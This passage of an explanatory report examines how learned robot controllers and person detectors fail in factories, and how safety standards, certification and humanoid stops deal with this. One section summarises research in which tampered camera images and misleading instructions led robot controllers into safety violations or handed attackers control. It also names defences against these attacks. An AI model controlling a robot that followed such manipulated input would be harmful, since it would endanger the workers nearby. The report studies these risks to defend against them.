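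With a faulty calibration, the camera images look normal but the arm moves in a slightly wrong direction. Extra training on disturbed images helped one model when a camera moved, but not when the calibration was off. Another model, X-VLA, succeeded 97% of the time despite calibration faults. It outputs the position the hand should reach, whereas most of the others output a small step from the current position. A fixed target probably lets the arm keep correcting its error, while wrong steps add up. But X-VLA's success rate dropped to 30% when Cui and colleagues remounted the fixed camera.

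Wrist cameras involve a similar trade-off. *LIBERO-Plus* found that they help a model keep working when the fixed camera moves. *RoboLab* (2026), which used another simulator, found that success often depended on the wrist camera staying close to its usual position. The same models succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts under different lighting, even when the light's intensity changed 500-fold.

Changes in lighting seem to do more harm on real robots than in simulation. *Mask World Model* (2026) reports 20 trials for each of four tasks and each kind of change. Its model succeeded 56% of the time under different lighting and 43% when the objects had unfamiliar colours. *WLA³* (2026) reports success rates of 82% for its own model and 66% for π0.5 on six real tasks with unfamiliar placements, lighting and backgrounds. These figures are not directly comparable with the simulation results because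 the models and tasks differ, but simulated lighting may miss effects such as the circuit-board reflections that made Neuromeka's conventional vision software fail.

Blocked views and delays also cause many failures. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark of seven models published in November, reports that models keep an average of 33% of their normal success when something blocks the view and 48% when commands reach the arm late. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), changing conditions while the robot is already working lowers models' scores by a further 14 to 28 points. Such changes happen in factories too, as when the sun comes out or someone puts a box down halfway through a cycle.

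Better training can recover part of the loss. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) reports a method that raised success in simulation from 19% to 63% in cluttered scenes and from 66% to 78% under changed lighting. Even with this method, more than a third of attempts in cluttered scenes failed.

A factory can prevent many of these changes. An integrator can bolt the cameras down, shade the windows, keep the instruction's wording fixed and have the robot check a reference mark at the start of each shift. The remaining changes will mostly spoil parts or stop the line, because the gripper misses a part or bends a cable. A shifted camera can also send the arm somewhere the operator does not expect, where it could hurt her if nothing else limits its speed or reach.

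### Failures that look like success

A robot that detects a dropped part can stop or try again. Neuromeka's robot did neither with its two faulty joints, because the controller had reported success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that if developers use the robot's own success reports to select training data, the next model will be trained to imitate the false successes.

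Failure detectors try to catch such problems while the robot is working. Some read the numbers that pass between the layers of the controller's network. A small second network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns them into a risk score r at each moment t. The detector raises an alarm when

r_t > μ_t + q

μ_t is the typical score of successful runs at that point in the task. Engineers choose the margin q so that only a set share of successful runs, say 10%, would trigger an alarm. The calculation holds only if later runs resemble those used to set the margin. If the lighting changes, the scores of successful and failed runs may both shift, making the detector unreliable at the same time as the controller.

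In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by adding runs with clutter and reworded instructions to the detector's data. They measured the result with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. On a real robot running π0, the change raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With a different version of π0, the new detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for raising an alarm on every run. The π0 result is poor, although the new detector's scores are averages over many alarm thresholds and the best single threshold would do better.

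Another approach compares two copies of the controller, trained on the same data in a different order. If the data clearly show what to do in a situation, the copies should agree. If the situation is unfamiliar, each copy has to guess, and the guesses tend to differ. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, applied this idea to models that refine random numbers into motions. At each refinement step s, copy 1 shifts the numbers by v₁ and copy 2 by v₂. The detector averages

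[s/(1 − s)]·‖v₁ − v₂‖²

over all steps, from s = 0 for random numbers to nearly 1 for a finished motion. The weight in front is 1 halfway through and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about the nearly finished motion counts most.

The method reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of good runs it left alone. It raised false alarms on 19% of good runs. If both figures cover the same runs, it missed about 37% of failures. On the real robot, balanced accuracy was 73% with two copies and 78% with four. Using four copies added a quarter of a second to each prediction.

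A detector like this would be a burden at Neuromeka's station. In a shift with 500 cables and three failures, it would raise about 94 false alarms and catch two of the failures. If each alarm stopped the robot, the plant would have dozens of stoppages to prevent two spoiled joints. Detectors are more useful where failures are common, or where an alarm only marks a part for closer inspection.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports strong simulation results for a newer detector, MIND. It measures how well the detector's scores separate failing runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With π0.5, MIND reached 0.991. A detector that used the network's raw internal activity reached 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms. These figures do not show how many failures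 MIND would miss, which depends on where engineers set the alarm threshold. The researchers also tested MIND on a physical robot and concluded that it helps detect failures there too.

MIND can also show engineers why the alarm went off. It breaks the network's internal activity down into thousands of features and names those that reliably accompany a recorded fact, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the closing feature is active but the near-bowl feature is not, the network commanded the gripper to close too early. If both are active, the network's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong. An engineer might fix the first fault with more demonstrations of the grasp and the second by checking the camera.

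None of these detectors is a safety function. A missed failure usually spoils a part, but a badly gripped casting could fall on someone's foot. Catching two out of three such failures is not enough, so the integrator needs a gripper that holds the casting even when the controller makes an error.

### When a successful motion is dangerous

The lathe robot could pick up a casting cleanly but hold its sharp rim at the height of the operator's face while carrying it to the machine. Because the task succeeds, the motion would count as a full success and would not trigger a failure detector.

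Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, argue that researchers often confuse safety with performance. By their definition, a robot that stalls or fails its task has not necessarily done anything unsafe. They define three levels of violation, based on ISO/TS 15066:

| Level | What the robot does wrong | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Brings a hazardous tool too close to a person | Distance between tool and person > set minimum |
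| Dangerous | Moves itself or an object too fast | Speed ≤ set maximum |
| Risky | Touches something off limits | No contact with any forbidden object |

These rules make safety measurable independently of the task, but they are cruder than the specification because they don't tie the distance to the robot's speed or limit contact force. They also work only if someone has already identified the hazardous tools and forbidden objects.

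A robot that handles unfamiliar objects might have to identify them itself. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models have the common sense to do so. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), used hospital reports of real injuries and tested the effect of written rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the desired answer 88% of the time with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as its rules, and 95% of the time with a longer set that a Gemini model had generated.

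The second version is harder. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) turned injury reports from US emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos, and people judged which answers were right. It also used 164 images, each accompanied by a robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift with one arm. The model had to point to objects that the robot could handle safely.

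Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, named the likely injury in written scenarios 92% of the time on average. They did worse on questions closer to a robot's work. The best models reached 74% when judging how an action would affect safety. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. In 39 to 75% of cases in the image test, models pointed to an object that broke the stated limits. They most often misjudged what a particular gripper could hold.

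Timing was also a problem when the models had to find the last moment in each video at which someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, enough time for a person to walk 1.2 metres. Smaller models, which could run fast enough on the robot itself, generally scored even lower. Jindal and colleagues improved the results by letting models reason for longer and by training them to work through the robot's limits before answering, but longer reasoning delays the answer.

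The results date from September 2025, and newer models may well do better. The questions have little to do with factories, since many concern accidents such as a child swallowing pills. They are still relevant to a lathe cell because recognising a hazard in a description is much easier than acting on it in time.

A misjudgement of this kind can injure someone directly, unlike most of the failures above. Factories can avoid many such judgements because they know their parts in advance, so the integrator can deal with hazards such as the sharp rim. A robot with an open-ended job may meet hazards that nobody has assessed. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's layered approach, in which the model reasons about whether an action is safe and lower-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. The lower layer could keep the arm from hitting the operator, but it would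 not by itself recognise that a casting has a sharp edge.

### Deliberate interference

An attacker can exploit the same sensitivity to images and words that causes accidental failures. Huang and colleagues tested two learned controllers against their three levels of violation. Tampering with the camera images led to a violation in 52% of the critical cases, 67% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the risky ones. The motions stayed smooth, so an observer might get little warning. The researchers also confirmed the effect on physical robots.

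Attackers can also exploit the instructions a robot receives. Kube and colleagues cite research in which misleading text or images badly degraded the performance of vision-language-action models and, in some cases, gave the attacker full control of the robot's actions. A model that accepts free-form instructions is more vulnerable to these attacks than Neuromeka's controllers, which take their next step from a fixed program.

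If a plant runs its model on a remote server, network delays can make the robot fail. The models in *LIBERO-MOR* succeeded about half as often as normal when their commands arrived late. An overloaded connection can cause such delays, and so can an attacker who doesn't alter any data.

Developers can make the models themselves harder to mislead. Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of defence: adding tampered images to the training data, and transforming incoming images before they reach the model so that the tampering loses its effect. Google DeepMind is developing automated tests that continually search its robot models for weaknesses. Under Kube and colleagues' criteria, the robot should also detect attacks, report when its confidence is low and fall back to a safe behaviour.

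Other defences do not depend on the model. An integrator can run the model on a computer inside the plant, restrict who may give it instructions, have the program choose those instructions from a fixed list, and set the robot to discard commands that arrive too late. Discarding a command may stop the line, but that is usually better than having the robot move based on outdated information.

To protect people, the integrator has to assume that these measures will sometimes fail. An independent safety controller can still enforce the distance and speed rules in *ANNIE*, provided that the attacker cannot reach it too. The third rule, against touching forbidden objects, is harder to enforce this way. A safety controller can keep the arm out of a fixed area around a machine, but it usually cannot distinguish a dangerous object in the gripper from a safe one.

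## Can machine learning be trusted to protect people?

A safety scanner can stop a robot arm but cannot tell a worker from a trolley, which a neural network often can. Neuromeka's soldering station used a learned monitor to slow its arms, though only as a research prototype. To use such a network as a safety function, an integrator would have to show that it almost never misses a person. Performance level d, which many cells need, allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours.

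### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a detector fails dangerously at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without such a failure is e^(−λT). A developer who wants 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million has to test for so long that a detector with exactly that rate would pass only one time in 20:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ = 3 million hours

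One machine would have to run day and night for about 340 years, or 3 million hours, to meet the requirement. If one dangerous failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours.

A thousand machines could collect three million hours in about four months, but something else would have to protect the people nearby during that time, and the count would start again whenever the developer retrained the network. Hours with nobody near the robot also provide no evidence that the network protects people. If the operator of a lathe cell approaches the arm six times an hour, three million hours contain 18 million approaches. The developer could run recorded or simulated approaches through the network much faster than real time, but they would have to be as varied as real ones.

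### Why a laser scanner needs no such test

Engineers can work out the grade of a conventional device from its parts because they know how the parts fail. A laser weakens, dust covers the window, or a relay contact sticks. Engineers can estimate how often each of these faults occurs, and a self-test can detect most of them.

Suppose a scanner has two channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. Running 300 channels for six weeks without a failure is enough to support that figure. The scanner checks both channels every hour and stops the robot if either has failed. By chance alone, both fail within the same hour at a rate of

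(10⁻⁵)² × 1 = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

Shared causes such as overheating matter more. If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The total is still within level d, and showing this doesn't require centuries of testing.

The German research project RoKoRa built a robot radar of this kind, with two separate processors, according to the University of Kassel's *Safe human-robot collaboration with the help of high-resolution radars*. DGUV's *Safe human-robot collaboration by means of high-resolution radar* reports that the radar could detect objects of 40 to 55 millimetres at up to 1.2 metres, with a delay of a tenth of a second. It largely met the requirements for level d.

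Unlike hardware, a neural network's software does not wear out, and running a second copy adds no protection, because both copies make the same mistake on the same image. Hardware checks find only hardware faults. The chip company NVIDIA counts more than 22,000 safety mechanisms in IGX Thor, its computer for robots, which also has a separate safety processor with its own power and clock. These can detect a damaged chip, but not a network on an undamaged chip failing to recognize a person crouching in a fire suit.

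No one can write down exactly what a person looks like in an image, so the training data take the place of a specification, as Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. At the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), they set up three ceiling cameras around a robot arm and looked for situations in which ordinary detection software makes mistakes. In 2,520 images showing 7,532 people, the software missed 1,897 people, or 25%. The images were deliberately hard, with people hidden behind boxes or fully covered by clothing, so the rate in everyday use would be lower.

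Kurzidem and colleagues then calculated how many images in a row the system would have to combine to reach level b, which permits ten times as many failures as level d. If one detection in nine images is enough to stop the robot, the system fails only when the software misses the person in all nine. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million, which is below level b's limit of 10⁻⁵.

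But that limit is hourly, while the result covers only nine images. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 12,000 groups of nine, so about once every 20 hours the system would miss a person who stayed in view. To meet the hourly limit, the system would need 15 images, which take half a second to capture, and a person walks 80 centimetres in that time.

More seriously, the misses are not independent, as Kurzidem and colleagues state. One of their examples is a worker who bends down to tie a shoe. If he takes five seconds and the network does not recognise the pose, it can miss him in all 150 images.

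### One half-hidden worker, four designs

Suppose the operator of the lathe cell leaves a tall trolley of castings near the arm and crouches behind it to pick up a dropped part. Only her shoulder shows in the camera image, and the network detects the trolley but not her. She then stands up and reaches past the trolley towards the lathe. Whether the arm can hit her depends on what the integrator lets the network control.

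The most cautious choice is to use AI only for the task. A learned controller plans the grasps, and a safety laser scanner, which doesn't have to recognise the operator, can always stop the motors. If the trolley is inside the protective zone, its wheels have already triggered a stop. The scanner detects her feet if she steps past a trolley that is just outside the zone. She could lean over the trolley with her feet outside the zone, so the integrator has to add a margin for her reach. The network's mistake doesn't affect her safety, but the arm stops for every trolley in the zone.

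An integrator can also let a learned detector add caution without ever removing it. The cell then follows the lower of two speed limits:

v = min(v_scanner, v_network)

If the network recognises the operator's shoulder, the arm slows before she emerges. If it misses her, the scanner's limit still applies. No error by the network can raise the speed above that limit, so the network needs no safety certificate. But the design can't recover output lost to needless stops. It also fails if an engineer later notices how well the camera works and shrinks the scanner's zone to speed up production. The operator then depends on the network, even if the safety file still describes it as an extra.

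Using different kinds of detectors that check each other can recover some lost output. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a project with a sister institute in Augsburg, a network distinguishes people from automated vehicles so that the arm slows or stops only for people. Conventional motion detection, which uses no machine learning, is meant to catch anyone the network misses. For example, if the network misses an operator reaching past a trolley, the motion detection still picks up her movement.

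The integrator then has to decide which detector takes priority. If any movement stops the arm, a passing vehicle will stop it too, so recognising vehicles has no benefit. If the label "vehicle" overrides the movement, someone walking close behind a vehicle is no longer protected. If the operator crouches motionless behind the trolley, both detectors miss her unless another camera has a better view.

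Adding a second detector also helps less than the separate error rates suggest if both tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose one approach in 100 is badly obscured, each detector independently misses half the people in those cases, and neither misses anyone otherwise. Each detector then misses one person in 200, but both miss the same person once in 400 approaches, rather than the once in 40,000 that multiplying their error rates would suggest.

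Finally, a developer could have the network itself certified and use it alone. If the network then missed the operator, the arm would keep moving, so the developer would have to show in advance that such misses are rare enough, including when the operator is behind a trolley. Restricting the conditions in which the network may work can make this easier. Kurzidem and colleagues listed such conditions for their laboratory, covering lighting, dust, walking speed and objects that block the view. A plant could ban tall trolleys near the cell, but the operator's safety would then depend on people obeying the ban, much as safety in the Litton storage system depended on people following the lock-out procedure.

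### The dispute over simple sensors

In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), Michael Bearman, a safety officer at the warehouse robot maker Vecna Robotics, supports letting AI choose routes and learn from repeated trips. But he wants an independent system with defined, verifiable logic to decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker.

Bearman's best argument is that engineers can't make a machine fail safely unless they know what it does when it fails, and nobody has a complete account of how a learned system behaves in every situation. New situations keep arising in a warehouse, such as a misplaced ladder or a worker wearing headphones. After an accident, investigators might also be unable to explain the system's decision. Bearman compares the system's errors to a chatbot's invented answers, but points out that this machine weighs 3,000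 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes). The comparison is loose, since a person detector does not generate text, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Engineers often describe safety as deterministic and AI as probabilistic, as David Brandt, the technology chief of Teradyne Robotics, does in Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*. A trained detector is usually deterministic too, in the narrow sense that the same image produces the same answer, but engineers have no way to know its answer for images they have not tried. Brandt does not rule out using AI to protect people. His company, which owns Universal Robots, is exploring whether AI could enforce "virtual fences" that a robot cannot cross.

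The case for learned protection starts with the limits of simple sensors. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift loading a trailer crawls or stops because its own sensors treat the nearby walls and cargo as obstacles. A more reliable scanner wouldn't help, because the walls really are that close. The forklift can work at a normal speed only if something establishes that no people are there. Simple sensors can also miss people, such as an operator leaning over the beam of an ankle-high scanner. A neural network that detects her whole body might protect her better, even if its nominal failure rate is worse.

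Certified 3D sensors without machine learning, such as Sonair's ultrasonic sensor, partly close this gap because they can detect a leaning person's head, but they cannot tell it from a box. If a robot cell can tolerate stopping for boxes, it has little need for a learned safety function. Such a function is much easier to justify where the robot has to work close to objects but keep away from people. For these robots, *Rethinking robotic safety*, an opinion piece in Robotics 24/7, recommends combining intelligent perception with a deterministic safety core.

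### NVIDIA Halos and the power to mute

NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics on 22 June. It combines the IGX Thor computer, safety software and example applications, and the company adapted much of it from its work on self-driving cars. In the trailer example, AI does more than add caution, because it can switch a protective function off. (A forklift is not an industrial robot in the usual sense, but the design could also serve an arm.)

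Cameras on the building cover the loading area, and machine-learning software tracks people and vehicles across them. A second program merges the reports from different cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late. A third program, on the separate safety processor, follows fixed rules. It mutes the forklift's own safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, and switches that system back on when a worker enters the area.

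Another monitor checks whether the camera images still resemble the network's training images. If a lamp fails or steam covers a lens, the monitor raises an alert and the forklift's own protection takes over again. This is a sensible default because camera trouble makes the forklift slower rather than more dangerous.

The half-hidden worker is a harder case. If she walks into the loading area in full view and then crouches behind a trolley, the system may still count her as present because it tracked her on the way in. If the trolley hid her from every camera as she entered, the system has no earlier sighting to rely on. The lighting is normal and the lenses are clean, so the monitor may detect no problem and leave the forklift's protection muted. Requiring high confidence, a setting developers can change, reduces false alarms, but it can also filter out an uncertain detection of her shoulder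 that should have restored protection.

NVIDIA does not report how often the cameras miss people. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept, a much earlier stage than certifying an installation at a particular warehouse.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, which the US accreditation board ANAB has accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Laurie Locascio, head of ANAB's parent organisation ANSI, says the accreditation confirms that the laboratory is competent and impartial enough to evaluate robotic AI systems. The accreditation is therefore a judgement about the inspectors and their procedures, and does not establish that any robot detects people reliably enough.

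A robot maker can ask NVIDIA's laboratory to check whether it has integrated NVIDIA's components correctly. If it has, the maker receives an inspection certificate, which it takes to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, that decides whether to certify the complete system. Agility, the first user of Halos, is following this route with its humanoid robot Digit. The inspection can save the outside body from examining the components again, but it can't replace evidence about how the maker's own detector performs. Because NVIDIA sells the platform that its laboratory inspects, the outside body's decision is the more important check.

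### Predicting what a person will do

All of these designs respond to where a person is now. In January 2026 the robot maker KUKA and the company Algorized announced a system that also predicts what the person will do next. Algorized (2026) describes a learned model that uses radar to classify each object as a person, a robot or something else. The model also detects breathing and heartbeat, so it can still recognize an operator who is standing still. It uses the person's path, posture and angle of approach to predict whether they are about to hand something over, walk past or get into danger, and the arm adjusts its speed in response.

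The announcement gives no error rate for these predictions and describes no test with a stated number of people. It cites a certificate for the Texas Instruments radar sensor, but not for Algorized's model. The sensor is certified at safety integrity level 2, which has the same range of failure rates as performance level d. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a simpler use for its radar, with an ordinary warning zone and stop zone and no prediction.

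Algorized also claims "zero latency" and immunity to blocked views. Any system needs some time to measure and compute, and the RoKoRa radar needed a tenth of a second. A metal trolley full of castings would still block the radar.

If the software wrongly predicts danger, the arm slows down unnecessarily, but if it misses a real danger, the operator can be injured. The arm in the earlier distance table reacts in 0.15 seconds and should stay 1.48 metres away from her when it moves at 1 m/s. Suppose the software predicts that she will walk past and lets the arm keep that speed when she is only 80 centimetres away. If she instead turns and walks straight towards it at 1.6 m/s, they collide about a third of a second later, with the arm still moving at 0.57 m/s. For the light Franka arm, that speed would be within the limit for bumping a free hand but more than twice the limit for clamping one.

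An integrator can avoid relying on predictions for safety by using them only to slow the arm earlier, while a certified sensor enforces the normal distance from people. A wrong prediction then doesn't reduce the operator's protection. But the plant gives up much of the high speed close to people that Algorized promises.

### Choosing a speed for each body part

RoboSAPIENS, a three-year EU research project that began in January 2024, lets robots revise their own behaviour while they work. The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (IFF) in Magdeburg is testing the idea on robot arms that share a workspace with people. Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry* describes a system that combines speed and separation monitoring with power and force limiting. The arm moves fast when nobody is near and slows around people to a speed suited to the closest body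 part.

According to All About Industries, cameras capture the person as a three-dimensional skeleton and distinguish the head, upper arms and hands. Software uses their positions, along with the robot arm's position and motion, to set the robot's speed limit. Near a hand, the limit is low enough that a collision should not hurt, and near the head it is much lower. The software also checks whether the robot could trap a body part against something fixed, because the limits for clamping are stricter.

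If the heavy trolley is missing from the software's model of the room, the software will wrongly classify the operator's hand as free at this last step, when it is between the arm and the trolley. By the earlier figures for the Franka arm, the software could then let the arm move at six times the safe speed.

Fraunhofer IFF calls its first findings promising but gives no error rates or cycle times. A similar system has been measured, however. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, had a KUKA arm tighten three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. The arm could move at 1.6 m/s when the person was far enough away. Close up, it slowed to 0.05 m/s for the head or lower legs, 0.1 for the hands, chest or upper arms, and 0.2 for the thighs. They compared four learned methods with a laser scanner, which always slowed the arm to 0.05 m/s, and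 with an arm that never sped up:

| Method | Longest delay | Distance a person walks in that time | Average cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Position of each joint | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 27.0 s |
| No detection, always slow | – | – | 35.1 s |

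The two methods that distinguish body parts shortened the cycle by more than 15% compared with the scanner, even though one of them had the longest delay. Some of that gain probably came from the higher speeds allowed near hands and thighs. Bricher and Müller left stopping distance out of their calculation because they wanted the arm to slow down rather than stop. The arm still travels while it slows, so a stricter calculation would require more distance and reduce the gain.

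One test compared the detectors with a motion-capture system that tracked markers on the person's body. With the person seated 5.5 metres from the camera and arms stretched out, the method that outlines body parts missed the left forearm in 41% of samples. The method that locates joints missed the right upper arm in 31% of samples when the person stood only 2.5 metres away. Missing an arm is dangerous because the robot's speed depends on the nearest body part the software has found. If the software misses a hand reaching for the engine block, the nearest part it finds may be the chest, half a metre farther back, and the robot may keep moving at full speed.

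Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task and repeated each cycle-time measurement ten times. They present the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. The figures suggest that recognising body parts can save time, but that these detectors, used alone, are far less reliable than level d requires.

### Checking a change before the robot makes it

A robot that revises its own behaviour could make that behaviour dangerous. Self-adapting machines usually run a software loop that monitors the situation, analyses it, plans a response and carries it out. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes how the RoboSAPIENS project adds a step called Legitimate, which checks a planned change against safety requirements before the robot applies it. The project tests changes on a digital twin, a virtual model of the robot and its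 surroundings.

Suppose a fallen box blocks the lathe robot's usual path and the software plans a detour. The twin simulates the detour first, and if the virtual arm comes too close to where the operator works, the software rejects the plan. But the simulation can reveal only the hazards included in the twin. If the twin omits a trolley, the software may accept a path that could trap the operator's hand against the real one.

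The tests may also be too weak. *UAMTERS* (2026) addresses this with mutation analysis, in which engineers deliberately alter the software and count how many of the altered versions the tests catch. A test suite that misses many of them is a poor basis for approving changes. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025), from the same project, tries to recognise conditions unlike those seen before. It evaluates this on autonomous ships and a service robot, so its results provide little evidence about protecting people beside an industrial arm.

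Self-revision also fits poorly with how integrators approve cells. Normally, a person must do a new risk assessment whenever the safety concept changes. With self-revision, software would do part of that assessment during operation, so a certifier would have to assess the checking software and every change it could approve. A more modest arrangement would let the robot revise its path and task order while the protective rules stay fixed.

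Fixed rules have the advantage that engineers can prove things about them. *LeanSafeHRC* (November 2026) presents a small program that uses the robot's current state, including its distance from a person, its speed and its contact force, to assign a level of risk and select a response. The developers wrote the program in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that its decision logic is correct. They demonstrated it in seven situations, from a robot working alone to an emergency.

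Such a proof eliminates one source of error, but it takes the program's input measurements as given. If a network misses the operator behind the trolley and gives the distance to the nearest person as three metres, the program correctly selects the response for three metres. Proving that the measurement is right would require an exact description of a person, which nobody has.

### What the technical standards cover

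ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international document on AI in safety functions. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A lathe cell with learned grasping and a safety scanner belongs to the second group. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. A robot cannot pass or fail it, whereas a robot can fail to reach a performance level. NVIDIA nevertheless lists it among the "rigorous standards" for inspecting Digit.

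A successor, TS 22440, is being developed, and NVIDIA says it leads the work. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The first part will contain requirements for the same three uses and is meant to be used alongside the existing standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German record of the project. The second part will give guidance and the third will give examples. The third part was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute helps write the document, say that developers cannot apply it yet.

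Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed a method from the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800. Developers define safety requirements, collect data, choose a network, measure its errors and correct the causes, then repeat the cycle until the evidence is strong enough. The machinery standards apply the same requirements to a learned function as to conventional software, but give little advice on how to show that it meets them. EU law adds further conditions for safety components that learn.

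No finished standard defines what evidence is sufficient to certify a learned person detector, so a developer has to persuade a certification body that the evidence is enough. An integrator can avoid this problem by using the network only to make the robot more cautious, because the scanner beside it can meet the existing standards on its own.

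## What changes when the robot walks?

Fences, laser scanners and learned detectors can all trigger the safety controller to stop the motors and, if necessary, cut their power. This makes a fixed arm safe, because spring-loaded brakes hold its joints in place. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the controller cuts their power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop.

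More factories will soon face this problem. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research projection that makers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Many of these makers want their robots to work among people without barriers.

### Cutting the power or stopping first

Engineers classify stops by when the motors lose power. In a category 0 stop, the safety controller cuts power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep power until the machine has come to rest. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop gently without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

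Suppose a humanoid is carrying a 20-kilogram box of castings to the lathe at 1 m/s when the operator steps into its path three metres ahead.

With a category 0 stop, the motors lose torque almost at once and the knees start to fold. The box in front of the robot's body pulls its centre of mass forward, so the robot tips towards the operator. The grippers may also let go of the box. The safety controller has done what it would do for a fixed arm, but the operator is in more danger than if the robot had stood still.

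With a category 1 stop, the robot takes another step or two to lose speed, brings its feet under the combined weight and lowers the box. It can then sit or squat in a position that needs no power, and the controller switches the motors off. If the robot reacts in 0.15 seconds and needs one more second to come to rest, it covers 0.65 metres, while the operator walks up to 1.84 metres towards it. Adding the 25-centimetre margin used earlier for the fixed arm gives a protective distance of 2.7 metres, so three metres is just enough.

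A two-legged robot's balance software has to keep working until the stop is complete. A fixed arm's safety controller does not depend on the software that plans the motion, because it can always cut the power. On a two-legged robot, a fault in the balance software may be the reason for the stop. Cutting the power then makes the robot fall, while leaving it on lets faulty software keep moving a heavy machine.

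Machine learning makes this harder to resolve. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility used NVIDIA's simulation software to develop Digit's whole-body control. If a learned controller keeps a robot upright, a controlled stop depends on that controller, so the integrator can no longer keep the controller out of the safety functions.

Suppose a walking robot makes ten controlled stops in an eight-hour shift, and a fall counts as a dangerous failure. To meet performance level d, it would have to fall less than once in every 1.25 million stops. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take 3.75 million stops without a fall. A simulator could run that many, but the result would be reliable only if the simulator modelled worn joints, wet floors and shifting loads accurately.

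Standing still is not fully safe either. A monitored standstill is hard to apply because a standing humanoid constantly makes small movements to keep its balance. The safety function has to allow these movements and still detect the start of a dangerous one. The battery can also fail without warning, which has the same effect as a category 0 stop.

### How far a fall can reach

Treating the robot as a falling pole gives a rough estimate of the danger area. If a robot L metres tall topples with stiff joints, its head lands L metres from its feet. It could fall in any direction, so the area is a circle of πL² square metres.

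The pole also gives the speed of the impact. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, and the energy this releases goes into rotation about the feet:

m·g·L/2 = ½·(m·L²/3)·ω²

Here m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and ω is the rate of rotation at landing. The head moves at ω·L, so it lands at

v = √(3·g·L)

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average height and weight of current humanoids. The study comes from a group at IEEE, the engineers' professional association, that collected data on more than 160 models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) gives the figures for Digit 5, Agility's newest version:

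| | Average humanoid | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.63 m | 1.81 m |
| Weight | 66 kg | 129 kg |
| Floor area the head can reach | 8.3 m² | 10.3 m² |
| Speed of the head at landing | 6.9 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Energy released | 530 J | 1,150 J |

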